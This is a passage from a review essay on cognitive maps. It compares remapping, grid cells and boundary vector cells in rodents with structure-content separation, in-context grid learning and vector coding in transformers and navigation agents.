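In global remapping, a place cell's firing in one environment doesn't predict its firing in another. Some cells stop firing, others start, and those active in both environments fire in unrelated places. In rate remapping, cells fire in the same places but at different rates. *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin* (Latuske, Kornienko and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Leutgeb and colleagues that produced both. Changing the colour or shape of an enclosure within one room mainly altered firing rates. Putting the same enclosure in another room caused global remapping in CA3, a subfield of the hippocampus.

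In 2007 Fyhn and colleagues recorded grid cells under both conditions. When the place cells changed only their rates, the grid cells barely changed. When the place cells remapped globally, the grid patterns shifted and rotated, but grid cells recorded near each other did so together. Nearby grid cells that fired together in the first room therefore also fired together in the second, which was not generally true of place cells. Agmon and Burak (2020) describe the same contrast at the population level: a group of grid cells with the same spacing uses one set of possible activity patterns everywhere, while place cells use a different set in each environment.

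The full evidence is more complicated. Grid cells with different spacings form separate modules, which can respond independently to a change, so an animal has several structural codes, each internally coherent. The type of remapping is also hard to predict. Latuske and colleagues point out that changing an enclosure from round to angular caused global remapping in one study and mostly changes in firing rate in another. In a third study, only four of six rats remapped strongly.

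The contrast nevertheless suggests a criterion, which a system meets if it uses one structural code in different environments and binds new contents to that code. Such a system can learn a new environment faster. A traveller that already knows the rules of a grid can work out the connections it hasn't used, so it only needs to visit every place rather than try every connection, as it would if it learned each one separately.

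### Remapping without reuse

Global remapping shows only that the code for the contents has changed. Two models illustrate how little this implies about reuse.

*Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* describes a model that has several units, or clones, for each observation, so that the same sight in two places can activate different units. The researchers trained it on random walks through five 5×5 rooms that contained the same 25 observations in different arrangements. The paper reports that the model came to use different clones in different rooms and could identify the room from a walk, although its training data didn't label the rooms. This reproduces global remapping. But Whittington and colleagues note in *How to build a cognitive map* that such a model has to learn each map from scratch, even if it has already learned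 similar ones.

The network in *Time Makes Space* learned only to encode the sensory signals that a simulated agent received as it explored. When the agent moved to a second room, 39 of the selected units stopped firing, 94 started and 130 fired in both rooms. When the agent returned to the first room, the old firing fields came back. This closely resembles remapping in the hippocampus, but encoding what the agent senses doesn't require general knowledge of space.

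### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that does reuse structure. The model (TEM) is named after Tolman and the neuroscientist Howard Eichenbaum, who studied the hippocampus's role in memory. It moves around a graph, receives an arbitrary object at each node, and has to predict the next object from its latest action.

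TEM has a structural code *g* for its position, which corresponds to the medial entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found. Each action *a* has its own matrix of learned weights, *W*ₐ, which updates the position:

*g*ₜ₊₁ = σ(*g*ₜ*W*ₐ),

where σ is a non-linear function. This is path integration, but it also works on graphs that aren't spatial. In a family tree, for example, the action "uncle" must change *g* in the same way as "father" followed by "brother".

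A second code, *x*, represents the object. TEM's hippocampal code *p* combines the two by multiplying every element of one by every element of the other:

*p*ᵢⱼ = *g*ᵢ*x*ⱼ.

Each hippocampal unit in TEM fires only when a particular structural unit and a particular sensory unit are both active. TEM stores these combinations in connections that strengthen immediately when units fire together. It can then use a position to retrieve the object previously observed there, or an object to retrieve the positions where it was observed.

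The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM) stores structure and content in separate weights. The weights that update *g*, its representation of location, change slowly during training and are the same in every environment. The memory connections change at every step and are reset in each new environment. TEM learns general rules of movement by training on many environments, so in a new one it only has to learn where the objects are.

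After this training, TEM could predict the object at a previously visited place even when it returned from a new direction. Its accuracy in a new environment depended on how many places it had visited rather than how many connections it had travelled, as expected if it had learned the structure. Many of its structural units resembled grid cells and kept their patterns across environments, while its hippocampal units resembled place cells and remapped.

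Whittington and colleagues built the separation of *g* from *x* into TEM's architecture, so TEM isn't evidence that a network would discover the separation on its own. TEM did learn a structural code that works in new environments and resembles the one in the entorhinal cortex.

### How random is global remapping?

TEM also predicts that when an animal's hippocampal cells remap between environments, each cell's firing can move only between places where its structural input fires. Global remapping is usually thought to be random. Suppose a structural unit on the 4×4 grid fires at F, H, N and P, which are two steps apart, and a hippocampal unit combines this input with the sight of a frog. In the first environment the frog is at F, so the hippocampal unit fires at F. If the frog is at P in the second environment, the hippocampal unit fires at P instead, and if the frog is at M, where the structural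 unit doesn't fire, the hippocampal unit is silent. These changes would seem unpredictable to an observer who saw only the hippocampal unit.

To test this, Whittington and colleagues used existing recordings of place and grid cells from the same animals. Seven rats had explored two boxes with different cues, and four mice had explored a real and a virtual enclosure. For each pair of a place cell and a grid cell, they found the spot where the place cell fired most and measured how strongly the grid cell fired there. They then correlated these values between the two environments. If place cells remapped at random, the correlation should be about zero.

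With strict criteria for including cells, the correlation was 0.32 for 115 pairs in the rats and 0.27 for 64 pairs in the mice. Both were higher than chance, based on a comparison with randomly shifted place fields. Looser criteria gave correlations of 0.63 and 0.54. A second measure was significant in the rats but only suggestive in the mice.

A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, but it is consistent with TEM, because the same analysis of the model's own units gave 0.31. The correlation may be weak because a place cell receives input from several grid modules and the experimenter doesn't know which ones matter to it. But the result would also be expected if place cells merely received some input from grid cells, without the specific combination of structure and content that TEM proposes. Latuske and colleagues also report that place cells still prefer particular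 places after large lesions of the medial entorhinal cortex, so grid cells can't be their only source of spatial information.

A more distinctive result comes from mice that ran laps of a track and received a reward every fourth lap. Some hippocampal cells fired at one spot on only one of the four laps. Whittington and colleagues compared two environments and found that these cells tended to fire at a different spot but on the same lap. TEM behaves the same way, because the animal sees the same things on every lap and only the structural code can distinguish the laps. TEM also predicts entorhinal cells that track the four-lap cycle, but the original experiment didn't record from the entorhinal cortex.

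### The same memory in a transformer

TEM's memory turns out to be closely related to attention. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, show this by writing out what happens when TEM uses its present position *g*ₜ to retrieve an object. If *g*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ are the position and object codes at an earlier step *i*, one step of retrieval gives approximately

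retrieved object = α Σᵢ (*g*ₜ · *g*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ,

where α is a constant. TEM compares its present position with every earlier one and adds up the objects it met, giving more weight to those from similar positions. Attention in a transformer does almost the same thing:

retrieved object = Σᵢ softmaxᵢ(*g*ₜ · *g*ᵢ / √*d*) *x*ᵢ.

The softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, and *d* is the number of dimensions compared. When the traveller returns to F, its current position matches the earlier one, so attention retrieves whatever was at F.

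In this comparison, *g* corresponds to a transformer's position encoding. In TEM it represents where the traveller is on the map, whereas an ordinary position encoding represents where a token comes in the sequence and therefore differs between two visits to F. To build a transformer with map-based encodings, Whittington and colleagues made attention compare only positions and retrieve only objects, restricted it to past experience, and updated the position encoding with a learned matrix for each action. The encodings developed patterns like those of grid cells. The new model also learned much faster than TEM, though the researchers caution that they hadn't optimised TEM's code for speed.

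The derivation shows that attention can implement a memory like TEM's if the transformer has a suitable code for position. It simplifies TEM by leaving out a non-linearity and allowing only one step of retrieval. It doesn't apply to ordinary language models, whose position encodings don't follow a traveller's actions and whose attention can mix position with content.

Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, removed one limitation of that design. A MapFormer receives actions and objects in one stream of tokens and has to learn which are which. It turns each token into a set of rotations and adds up the angles to track position. After the model was trained on grids, actions in opposite directions produced opposite rotations, while objects produced almost no rotation and so barely changed the position.

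The researchers trained small networks on grids 64 places wide and tested them on sequences twice as long, on grids twice as wide where 80% of places were empty instead of half. They scored only predictions for places the network had visited before:

| Network | Accuracy on grids like those in training | Accuracy on larger, emptier grids |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, one layer | 0.46 | 0.39 |
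| Standard transformer, four layers | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| MapFormer limited to one dimension of movement | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Full MapFormers, one layer | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |

The third row shows that a MapFormer's advantage depends on a position code that suits the environment. A code that can represent movement along only one dimension doesn't work on a two-dimensional grid. Adding angles also assumes that the order of moves doesn't matter. Order doesn't matter for east and south on an open grid, but it does for "father" and "brother", so family trees need a slower version of the method. On ordinary text, a 12-layer MapFormer predicted words slightly better than a standard transformer but showed no clear improvement on a grammar test.

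### Names and roles in language models

Baumgartner and colleagues trained their networks on grids where no name ever meant the same place twice, so the networks had to rely on structure. General language models are a better test of whether structure separates from content without such pressure. Qin and colleagues looked for this separation in 11 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 600 million to 70 billion parameters. They used 14 relational settings, including family trees, age comparisons and networks of biological interactions. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things, and the model had to answer a question about them.

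To learn how the models stored this information, the researchers ran what they call mosaic experiments. They recorded a model's internal activity on different prompts, combined parts of the recordings, and had the model answer questions from the result. In the first experiment, the main prompt was "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and the other was "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". They replaced the activity at the first "Beth" with the activity at the first "Eve".

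The model named Alice as Eve's mother. If the activity at Eve's name had contained the fact that Daisy was her mother, the model should have named Daisy. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, so Eve had taken Beth's role in the whole family. The order of the names can't explain this, because replacing the first "Beth" would turn the text into "Alice has daughter Eve; Beth has daughter Carol", in which Eve has no daughter. The models had apparently represented a three-person structure separately from the names and attached each name to a role. The result held in every setting and every model that could do the task.

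Qin and colleagues next tested whether a name and its role simply add together. If *a*(*n*, *s*) is the activity for name *n* in role *s*, this would mean

*a*(*n*, *s*) ≈ φ(*n*) + ψ(*s*),

where φ depends only on the name and ψ only on the role. Moving from one role to another should then change the activity by the same amount for every name. The researchers estimated this change by putting one name in two different roles and subtracting the results. They added the difference to one person in a new prompt and subtracted it from another, and the model responded as if the two had swapped places. This worked in most settings and models.

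TEM's hippocampal code multiplies structure and content, whereas these models add them. Both methods can attach new content to an old structure, but addition makes it easier to change the role without changing the name. This is why a difference taken from one set of names could work on another.

### Links or coordinates

A model with a separate code for roles might still give each person a position in one coordinate system as it reads, much as path integration does for places. Or it might store the stated links between people and combine them only when a question requires it.

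To distinguish these possibilities, Qin and colleagues used two prompts that differed only in their first relationship. In the main prompt, Alice has a daughter Beth, who has a daughter Carol, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter. In the other, Alice has a mother Beth, who has a daughter Carol, so Carol is Alice's sister. They replaced the main prompt's activity for the second relationship, including Carol's name, with the corresponding activity from the other prompt. The model should then treat Carol as Alice's sister if that activity represented her position relative to Alice, but still as her granddaughter if it represented only Carol's link to Beth.

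The models generally answered "granddaughter", so they were mostly combining separate links when they were asked the question. But some answers shifted towards the other prompt, and a few matched it closely. This happened mainly with family trees, where the activity at the relationship words also reflected the earlier relationship. Qin and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that it may depend on patterns in the training text. Coordinates also offer little advantage when there are only two links, so the result may not hold for a long description of a city. Researchers still disagree about whether people represent such relationships as graphs or coordinates.

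In the last experiment, Qin and colleagues studied how the models get from a name to a role and back. Attention uses keys to decide which earlier information to retrieve and values to supply it. They found evidence of two separate sets of key-value pairs, one for each direction. When they changed only the values that linked Alice's role to her name, the model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter but gave Daisy as Beth's mother, so the false memory they had implanted appeared in only one direction.

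The two answers can't both be true of the same family tree. On a paper map, replacing the name A with Z would change every answer about that place at once. The language models have a common structure but separate pathways into and out of it, so an error in one pathway need not affect the other. However, the edit was artificial and doesn't show that the unedited models are often inconsistent in this way.

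### Grids learned from the prompt

The words used in family trees, such as "daughter", already imply a familiar structure. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested whether a language model could find a structure not stated in the prompt. They arranged unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid, then gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model a list of the words visited on a random walk across it. They averaged the model's activity over each word's recent appearances.

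As the walk got longer, these averages rearranged themselves. Plotted along the two directions in which they varied most, they formed a recognisable grid. Walks on a hexagonal lattice and pairs of neighbours from a ring produced those shapes. To measure the fit, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

*E* = Σᵢⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²,

where *h*ᵢ is the average activity for word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. Low energy means that neighbours have similar activity. It would also be zero if every word had the same activity, but the plots rule this out. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word.

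The researchers considered whether Llama was simply copying neighbours it had seen earlier in the walk. On a grid of 25 places, they estimated the chance that a given word has appeared after *l* words as 1 − (24/25)ˡ, which is 87% after 50 words. A model that copied would improve quickly at first and then level off. Llama improved slowly and then faster, which fits neither that curve nor the curve for a copying model that needs to see each word twice.

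The picture of the grid has a simpler explanation, though. If attention adds a little of the previous word's activity to the present word's, then averaged over a long walk, the activity for "apple" would contain a little of each of its neighbours' activity, and theirs would contain a little of the activity for "apple". Neighbours would end up close together even if the model had never worked out that the words form a grid. Barenholtz's worry about geography therefore applies here too. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers edited activity along the plotted directions and this affected the model's predictions, but a model can predict a neighbour without representing the whole grid.

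The model also kept the old structure alongside the new one. When Park and colleagues placed the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the normal order remained in the two strongest directions and the scrambled order appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model followed the scrambled order anyway.

### Structure that the model does not use

If a model has represented the layout, it should be able to answer other questions about it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) first made a very small change to the task. Four open models could usually continue the random walk when it was at the start of their own reply. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. In both cases, the layout was about equally clear in the models' activity as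 they processed the walk.

They then gave the models a new task on the same grid. After the walk, the model saw examples of a rule, such as pairs of words two steps apart in the same direction, and had to apply the rule to another word. On 4×4 grids the models got about 40% right. Even this score may overstate how much the models used the grid. Only eight pairs of places are two steps apart in a given direction, and six of them appeared as examples. The examples and the question use 13 of the 16 words, so a model that guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. For the one-step rule, guessing any neighbour that had appeared in the walk would also give 33%.

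Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the difficulty of the rule doesn't explain the failure. In the examples, the activity for the words also reflected the layout less well than it had during the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert, meaning present but not used in the new task.

The reasoning models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line but very poorly on grids. Stronger models have since replaced these, so the failure isn't a guide to current models, but it shows that writing out long chains of reasoning didn't by itself solve the problem. The Gemini models made no errors when given the coordinates, and could often tell that a walk came from a 4×4 grid, so their trouble was in recovering or using the exact layout.

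Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that three Qwen3 models did better with up to 32 worked examples than with none. Each example contained a complete walk, the rule and the answers, on a grid of the same shape but with the words (names of fruit) in different places. Examples from graphs of other shapes also helped.

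Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't make the layout any easier to decode from the models' activity. But it did increase how much the models' answers suffered when Matsutani and colleagues removed the part of the activity that represented the layout, compared with removing an unrelated part. The examples had therefore led the models to make more use of a structure they already represented. This accounts for only part of the improvement in their answers, and the researchers note that the models could also have learned to answer by elimination.

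### When the code changes but the map does not

The same experiment is a problem for any test that looks only for remapping. As Matsutani and colleagues added examples, the model's code for the final grid moved into a different part of its activity, although the grid and its walk stayed the same. A probe fitted without examples could no longer read the layout properly. The activity had shifted nearly at right angles to the direction that represented the layout, but the places kept almost the same arrangement relative to each other. An experimenter who compared only individual units or reused an old probe might conclude that the model had made a new map.

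Low and colleagues (2021) found similar remapping in mice running along a virtual track that never changed. Hundreds of neurons in the entorhinal cortex switched back and forth together between different maps of the track, and the switches were related to how fast the mice ran. The activity of the whole population also shifted along a single direction, so position could still be read with a simple decoder. *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference* reports similar switching in networks trained both to track position and to report a context that had been signalled only briefly. The switching may therefore reflect an animal's internal state or its estimate of the context, and doesn't necessarily mean that the animal has mistaken the track for a new one.

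A change in the neural code for an unchanged room can also reflect a better map. Whittington and colleagues describe rodents that explored two identical boxes joined by a corridor. At first their grid cells fired in the same pattern in both boxes, but with experience the cells developed a single pattern that covered the whole space and represented the boxes as two different places. A test that required the structural code to stay fixed would count this improvement as a failure.

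These cases suggest testing whether a network preserves and uses the relations between places, even if individual neurons respond differently. In a language model, an experimenter could find the change in activity that corresponds to one step east on a grid of fruit names, then add it to the activity for a place on a grid with other names. If the second context has shifted the whole code, the experimenter would have to correct for that shift first. A model that reuses one structural code should then answer as if it were one place further east, even though it has never seen that step with those names.

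## Vector coding, distance and direction

An animal or a network meets the seventh criterion, vector coding, if its internal activity represents the distance and direction from itself to an object, a boundary or a goal. A traveller on the 4×4 grid could recognise both F and P without knowing how to get from one to the other. The vector from F to P, two steps east and two steps south, contains that information.

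Direction can be relative to the world (allocentric) or to the body (egocentric). When a rat turns round, the code for "a wall 10 cm to the north" stays the same, but the code for "a wall 10 cm to my left" changes. *Neuronal vector coding in spatial cognition*, by Bicanski and Burgess, reviews neurons of both types. Senses and muscles work relative to the body, but a memory relative to the world needs only one record of a place, whichever way the animal faces. To convert between the two, the brain has to use the animal's heading. For example, if a rat facing east has an object on its right, the object is to the south. Some neurons respond to a boundary only when the animal also faces a particular way, as models of this conversion had predicted.

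### Boundary vector cells

Theorists proposed boundary vector cells before anyone had recorded one. In 1996 John O'Keefe and Neil Burgess recorded place cells in rectangular boxes of different sizes and found that many fired in predictable positions, such as the south-west corner of every box. Burgess could explain this by assuming that each place cell added up inputs that depended on the distances to particular walls. Lever (2026), in *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum*, describes how researchers later searched for neurons that supply such inputs and found them in the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus.

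A boundary vector cell fires when there is a boundary at its preferred distance *d* and preferred allocentric direction φ. *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields in adulthood* writes the response to a small piece of boundary, at distance *r* and direction θ from the animal, as a product of two Gaussians:

*g*(*r*, θ) ∝ exp[−(*r* − *d*)² / 2σ²_rad] × exp[−(θ − φ)² / 2σ²_ang].

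The first factor is largest when the boundary is at the cell's preferred distance, and the second when it is in the cell's preferred direction. The angular width σ_ang is constant, but σ_rad grows with *d*, so cells that prefer distant boundaries are less precisely tuned to distance. The cell's firing rate is the sum of *g* over all directions, using the nearest boundary in each.

Suppose a cell prefers a boundary 10 cm to the south, with tuning widths of 5 cm for distance and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) for direction. A piece of wall 20 cm due south produces exp(−2), or 14%, of the maximum response. A piece 10 cm away but 11 degrees off due south produces 61%. If the wall is both 20 cm away and 11 degrees off, the two factors multiply to give about 8%.

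The model predicts that a cell that fires along the south wall of the box should also fire along the north side of a barrier placed across the middle, because the barrier is a second boundary just to the south, whereas a cell that recognised only the south end of the room should not. Stewart, Jeewajee and colleagues (2014), in *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum*, tested this with 57 cells that fired near the edge of an enclosure. Of these, 42 (74%) met the criterion of a second field along at least half of the barrier, with firing at 40% or more of the cell's peak rate.

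Stewart and colleagues also tested whether the cells were responding to the look or feel of a wall. They pushed three square platforms together, then moved them 10 cm apart to create new drops between them. All nine cells suited to this test developed extra fields in the predicted places the first time the rats encountered the gaps. A drop looks and feels little like a wall to a rat, so the cells seem to represent boundaries fairly abstractly.

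Lever also recorded place cells alongside some boundary vector cells. When a rat moved between environments and the place cells remapped globally, many boundary vector cells kept their preferred distances and directions. Like grid cells, they seem to belong to a code that the brain reuses across environments.

### Objects, and objects that have gone

Object-vector cells, in the medial entorhinal cortex, have the same kind of tuning to separate objects. Andersson, Moser and Moser (2021), in *Visual stimulus features that elicit activity in object-vector cells*, identified them in mice with three trials: an empty box, the same box with a tower of toy bricks, and the box with the tower moved. They centred each cell's firing maps from the two tower trials on the tower, then correlated them. The maps would be similar for a cell whose firing field moved with the tower, but not for a place cell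 that always fired at one spot in the box. They also required the cell to gain a new field more than 4 cm from the tower's centre when the tower appeared. Of 492 cells, 67 (14%) met all their conditions.

Earlier work found that these cells respond to objects of many sizes, shapes and colours, familiar or not. Andersson and colleagues found that even a flat surface set into the wall raised the cells' firing about as much as the whole tower, although the cells' object-centred maps matched less well. The cells therefore represent where something is, largely regardless of what it is. Their preferred directions may rotate in a new environment, but Bicanski and Burgess report that these directions rotate together.

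Vector trace cells add memory to vector coding by keeping a field near an item after it has been removed. In *Vector Trace cells in the Subiculum of the Hippocampal formation*, Poulter, Lee and colleagues put objects and barriers into a rat's enclosure, then removed them. Of 253 cells that developed a field near the new item, 73 kept it after the item was gone. Lever recalls that when Poulter first saw two fields persist after two wine bottles had been removed, Poulter assumed he had loaded the previous trial by mistake.

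A lingering smell could have caused this, so for 13 cells the researchers rotated either the box and its floor or the cues in the room. The fields followed the room in every case, while a smell would have moved with the floor. The traces weakened over about two and a half hours but remained stronger than in other cells. They were also somewhat inaccurate, since the average distance grew from 19 to 26 cm, though direction barely changed. *Dynamic Updating of Cognitive Maps via Traces of Experience in the Subiculum* (Wang and Bicanski, 2026) models the traces as part of a process that compares what the animal perceives with what it remembers, and updates the memory when the two differ.

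A trace cell could help a rat return to something it can no longer perceive, which is closer to the purpose of a cognitive map than responding to a visible wall. But these experiments measured what makes the cells fire, and none changed a cell's vector to test whether the rat would then go somewhere else. Poulter and colleagues cite evidence that inactivating the part of the subiculum where most trace cells lie disrupts spatial memory, but inactivation also silences the other cells there.

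### Subtracting two positions

These cells represent vectors from the animal to something nearby. An animal or network can also compute the vector between two places if it has a suitable code for each. Number the grid's columns 1 to 4 from west to east and its rows 1 to 4 from south to north, so that J is at (2, 2) and D is at (4, 4). A traveller that has never gone from one to the other can subtract, as the mice with two food sites could have done:

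D − J = (4, 4) − (2, 2) = (2, 2).

The displacement from J to D is two steps east and two steps north, or (2, 2). The displacement from M, at (1, 1), to G, at (3, 3), is the same. Subtracting identifiers gives a different result for each pair. D − J has a 1 in D's slot and a −1 in J's, while G − M has its non-zero entries in two other slots, so a network that learned to use one difference would learn nothing about the other.

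Grid cells can also support subtraction, although each of them fires at many places. Consider positions along a line and two groups of grid cells, with spacings of 3 and 4 steps. Each group represents only the remainder after dividing the position by its spacing:

| Position | Remainder, spacing 3 | Remainder, spacing 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Difference | −1, equivalent to 2 | 1 |

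Within five steps in either direction, only +5, the correct distance, leaves remainders of 2 and 1. More groups extend the range. Rats have at least four, according to *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* (Tukker, Beed and colleagues, 2021).

The test for a network follows from the first example. If *h*(D) is the network's activity for place D, then one displacement should have the same code wherever it starts:

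*h*(D) − *h*(J) ≈ *h*(G) − *h*(M).

An experimenter should estimate the displacement from some pairs of places and test it on other pairs. Plain subtraction won't work with a code based on remainders, so the experimenter has to look for a single transformation that produces the same displacement from every starting place.

Editing the displacement should also redirect behaviour. Suppose the traveller is at M and its goal is F. It must first go north or east, since west would take it off the grid. If the experimenter adds *h*(D) − *h*(J) to the code for its position, the network should represent it at G, and it should go west. Adding half the difference should put it at J. An edit that merely favoured one direction of movement could produce one such result, but it would fail when the experimenter moved the goal.

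### Direction words in a language model

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for vectors in a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. They gave it sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 household objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. If the model places objects in a linear space, they reasoned, opposite relations should have opposite vectors, and the vector for a diagonal should be the sum of its parts:

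*r*(above and left) ≈ *r*(above) + *r*(left).

Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. Tehenan and colleagues then measured how far the vectors departed from the predicted geometry, both in the model's full activity and after principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions in which the vectors vary most. At layer 24 the angles were:

| Prediction | Error in the full activity | Error after reduction |
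|---|---|---|
| "Above" is the opposite of "below" | 63° | 12° |
| "Left" is the opposite of "right" | 15° | 5° |
| "In front" is the opposite of "behind" | 84° | 6° |
| Diagonals are sums (average of four) | 67° | 6° |

The fit looks excellent after reduction, but in the full activity "in front" and "behind" are nearly at right angles. Close agreement is much easier in two dimensions than in the model's 3,072. Two random directions in a plane lie within 10 degrees of each other about one time in 18. All four flat diagonals came within 9 degrees of the prediction, so chance is unlikely to explain the fit. But the reduction discards most of what distinguishes the vectors, and the paper reports no comparison with another set of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold".

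A bigger problem is that each sentence contains the answer. A probe that finds "above" in the activity may be detecting the word rather than the cup's position. The sums have the same weakness, because the description of a diagonal contains both component words. A model could pass by adding the features of "above" and "left", without representing a place up and to the left.

Tehenan and colleagues also added the vector for a relation to the model's activity just before it answered, and asked it to name the object's direction. The answer matched the added vector in 74.3% of 600 cases. The rate was 100% for above, below and left, 79% for right, 62% for in front and 5% for behind. They suggest that "in front of" is difficult because it has several words. That doesn't explain the low rate for "behind", which is a single word, or the perfect score for "to the left of", which also has several.

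The edits show that the vectors affect the answer, but a vector that made the word "above" more likely would have the same effect. A better test would require the model to make an inference. If the cup is above the table and the lamp is to the left of the table, the lamp is below and to the left of the cup. After an edit that moves the cup below the table, the model should place the lamp above and to the left of the cup. Tehenan and colleagues also leave out distance, so even complete success would show only a code for direction, not the full vector the criterion requires. The taxi model's goal compass is better evidence of a direction code, because setting it to a new direction changes where the taxi goes.

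### An agent with grid-like units

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) studied a network that navigated. They first trained a recurrent network on path integration. It received the speed and turning of a simulated rat and had to predict the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, which the experimenters calculated from the rat's true position and heading. About a quarter of the 512 units in one layer developed firing patterns like those of grid cells.

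They then connected this network to an agent that learned by trial and error to find a goal. When the agent reached the goal, it stored the activity of the grid layer there. On later trials it received both this stored pattern and the pattern for its current position, the two codes it would need for a subtraction. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the grid-like units improved navigation in difficult environments and helped the agent take shortcuts like those of mammals. In mazes, for example, the agent used newly opened doors that shortened its route.

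In the most relevant experiment, the researchers replaced the agent's stored goal pattern with the pattern for another location, and the agent went there and searched the area. The real goal was elsewhere, so the agent was evidently steering by the stored pattern. Silencing the most grid-like units harmed navigation more than silencing other units.

This is good evidence that the agent could use a pair of position codes to choose a direction. It doesn't prove that the agent subtracted one code from the other, because it had practised with goals throughout the arena and could have learned, region by region, which way to go for each combination of patterns. A stricter test would keep some combinations out of training and check whether a displacement learned in one part of the arena worked in another. The first network was also, in effect, trained to output position, whereas Othello-GPT had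 to discover the board from lists of moves.

### Where the grids come from

Grid patterns appeared in networks trained only to track their position, which suggested to many researchers that the brain may have grid cells because they solve that problem well. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) dispute this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained networks with many designs and settings, and almost all learned path integration, but almost none developed grids. Grids appeared when the researchers chose and tuned the training target to produce them.

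The target that works is a place cell with a surround, active at its centre and suppressed in a ring around it. The width of the ring favours patterns that repeat at a matching distance, whereas a plain bump has no preferred spacing. Real place cells don't generally look like this, so Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the modeller has built in the result. They add that the resulting units lack important properties of biological grid cells. The original network seems to have been sensitive to other choices too. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) reports that retraining it produced grid patterns reliably only with the original batch size of 10, meaning that the network adjusted its weights after every ten examples.

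Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* that grids appear robustly under the conditions their earlier theory specified, including a suitable target and a constraint that favours non-negative firing. They argue that the failures came from networks in which the theory predicts no grids. This answers the charge of fragility, but they partly concede the main point by agreeing that path integration alone is not enough to produce grids.

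Other researchers have tried to derive grids from requirements with a clearer purpose. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of such theories, cites *Actionable Neural Representations* (2023), by Dorrell, Latham and colleagues. They start from the requirement that an action should have the same meaning everywhere, so that a step north followed by a step south always cancels out. When they also require firing to be non-negative and limited, and position to be coded precisely, the best code they find consists of several groups of hexagonal grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves later obtained several groups from a network with no place-cell targets, using a training objective designed for the purpose.

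The dispute matters less than it may seem for deciding whether a network has a map. Networks can track position without grids, and a unit can look like a grid cell without contributing to any choice of route. Finding grid-like units is therefore a poor substitute for testing displacements directly. The altered goal patterns are better evidence than the grid patterns, and they would be just as good if none of the agent's units had looked like a grid cell.

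### A maze that no flat map can represent

Vector codes assume that the space has one consistent geometry, in which the displacement between two places doesn't depend on the route. Suppose that on the 4×4 grid, a step east from B leads through a hidden portal to O instead of C. A traveller who goes east twice from A arrives at O after a total movement of (2, 0), but the movements along any ordinary path from A to O add up to (2, −3). No set of coordinates can satisfy both, although a table of connections can include the portal like any other link.

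Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017) built a maze of this kind in *Wormholes in virtual space*. People in headsets walked through a virtual hedge maze in which two "wormholes" moved and rotated them without any visible break, and none of them noticed that the maze was impossible. They learned where objects were, and then had to find them again or head straight for them. They preferred routes through the wormholes when those were shorter. Their direct shortcuts were off by an average of 37 degrees in one experiment and 41 in the other, close to the 45 degrees expected if they had relied on the wormhole routes.

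Warren and colleagues conclude that people had a labelled graph, in which the links carry approximate lengths and the junctions carry approximate angles. A person can add these up along a remembered route to estimate a shortcut, and the estimates from different routes don't have to agree. A purely topological graph, which records only which places connect, can't explain why the shortcuts had consistent directions, and a single flat map can't explain why the directions contradicted each other.

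People's knowledge of real places has similar faults, so the faults aren't limited to impossible mazes, which may push people towards a representation they wouldn't otherwise use. Moar and Bower (1983), in *Inconsistency in spatial knowledge*, asked residents of Cambridge to estimate the angles between streets that formed triangles. People pulled each angle towards 90 degrees, so their estimates for the three angles added up to more than 180 degrees. Sadalla, Burroughs and Staplin (1980), in *Reference points in spatial cognition*, found that people judged the distance from an ordinary place to a landmark to be shorter than the distance back.

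Some distortions are compatible with a map. Most people think San Diego is west of Reno, because California is mostly west of Nevada, but it is east. A flat map with San Diego in the wrong position would produce the same mistake. Triangles whose angles add up to more than 180 degrees and distances that depend on the direction of travel are stronger evidence against a map, because no flat map can contain them. Even these could arise when people turn a consistent memory into an answer, for example by rounding angles to familiar ones. The wormhole shortcuts are stronger evidence still, because people had to walk them.

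### Graphs, maps and what a network needs

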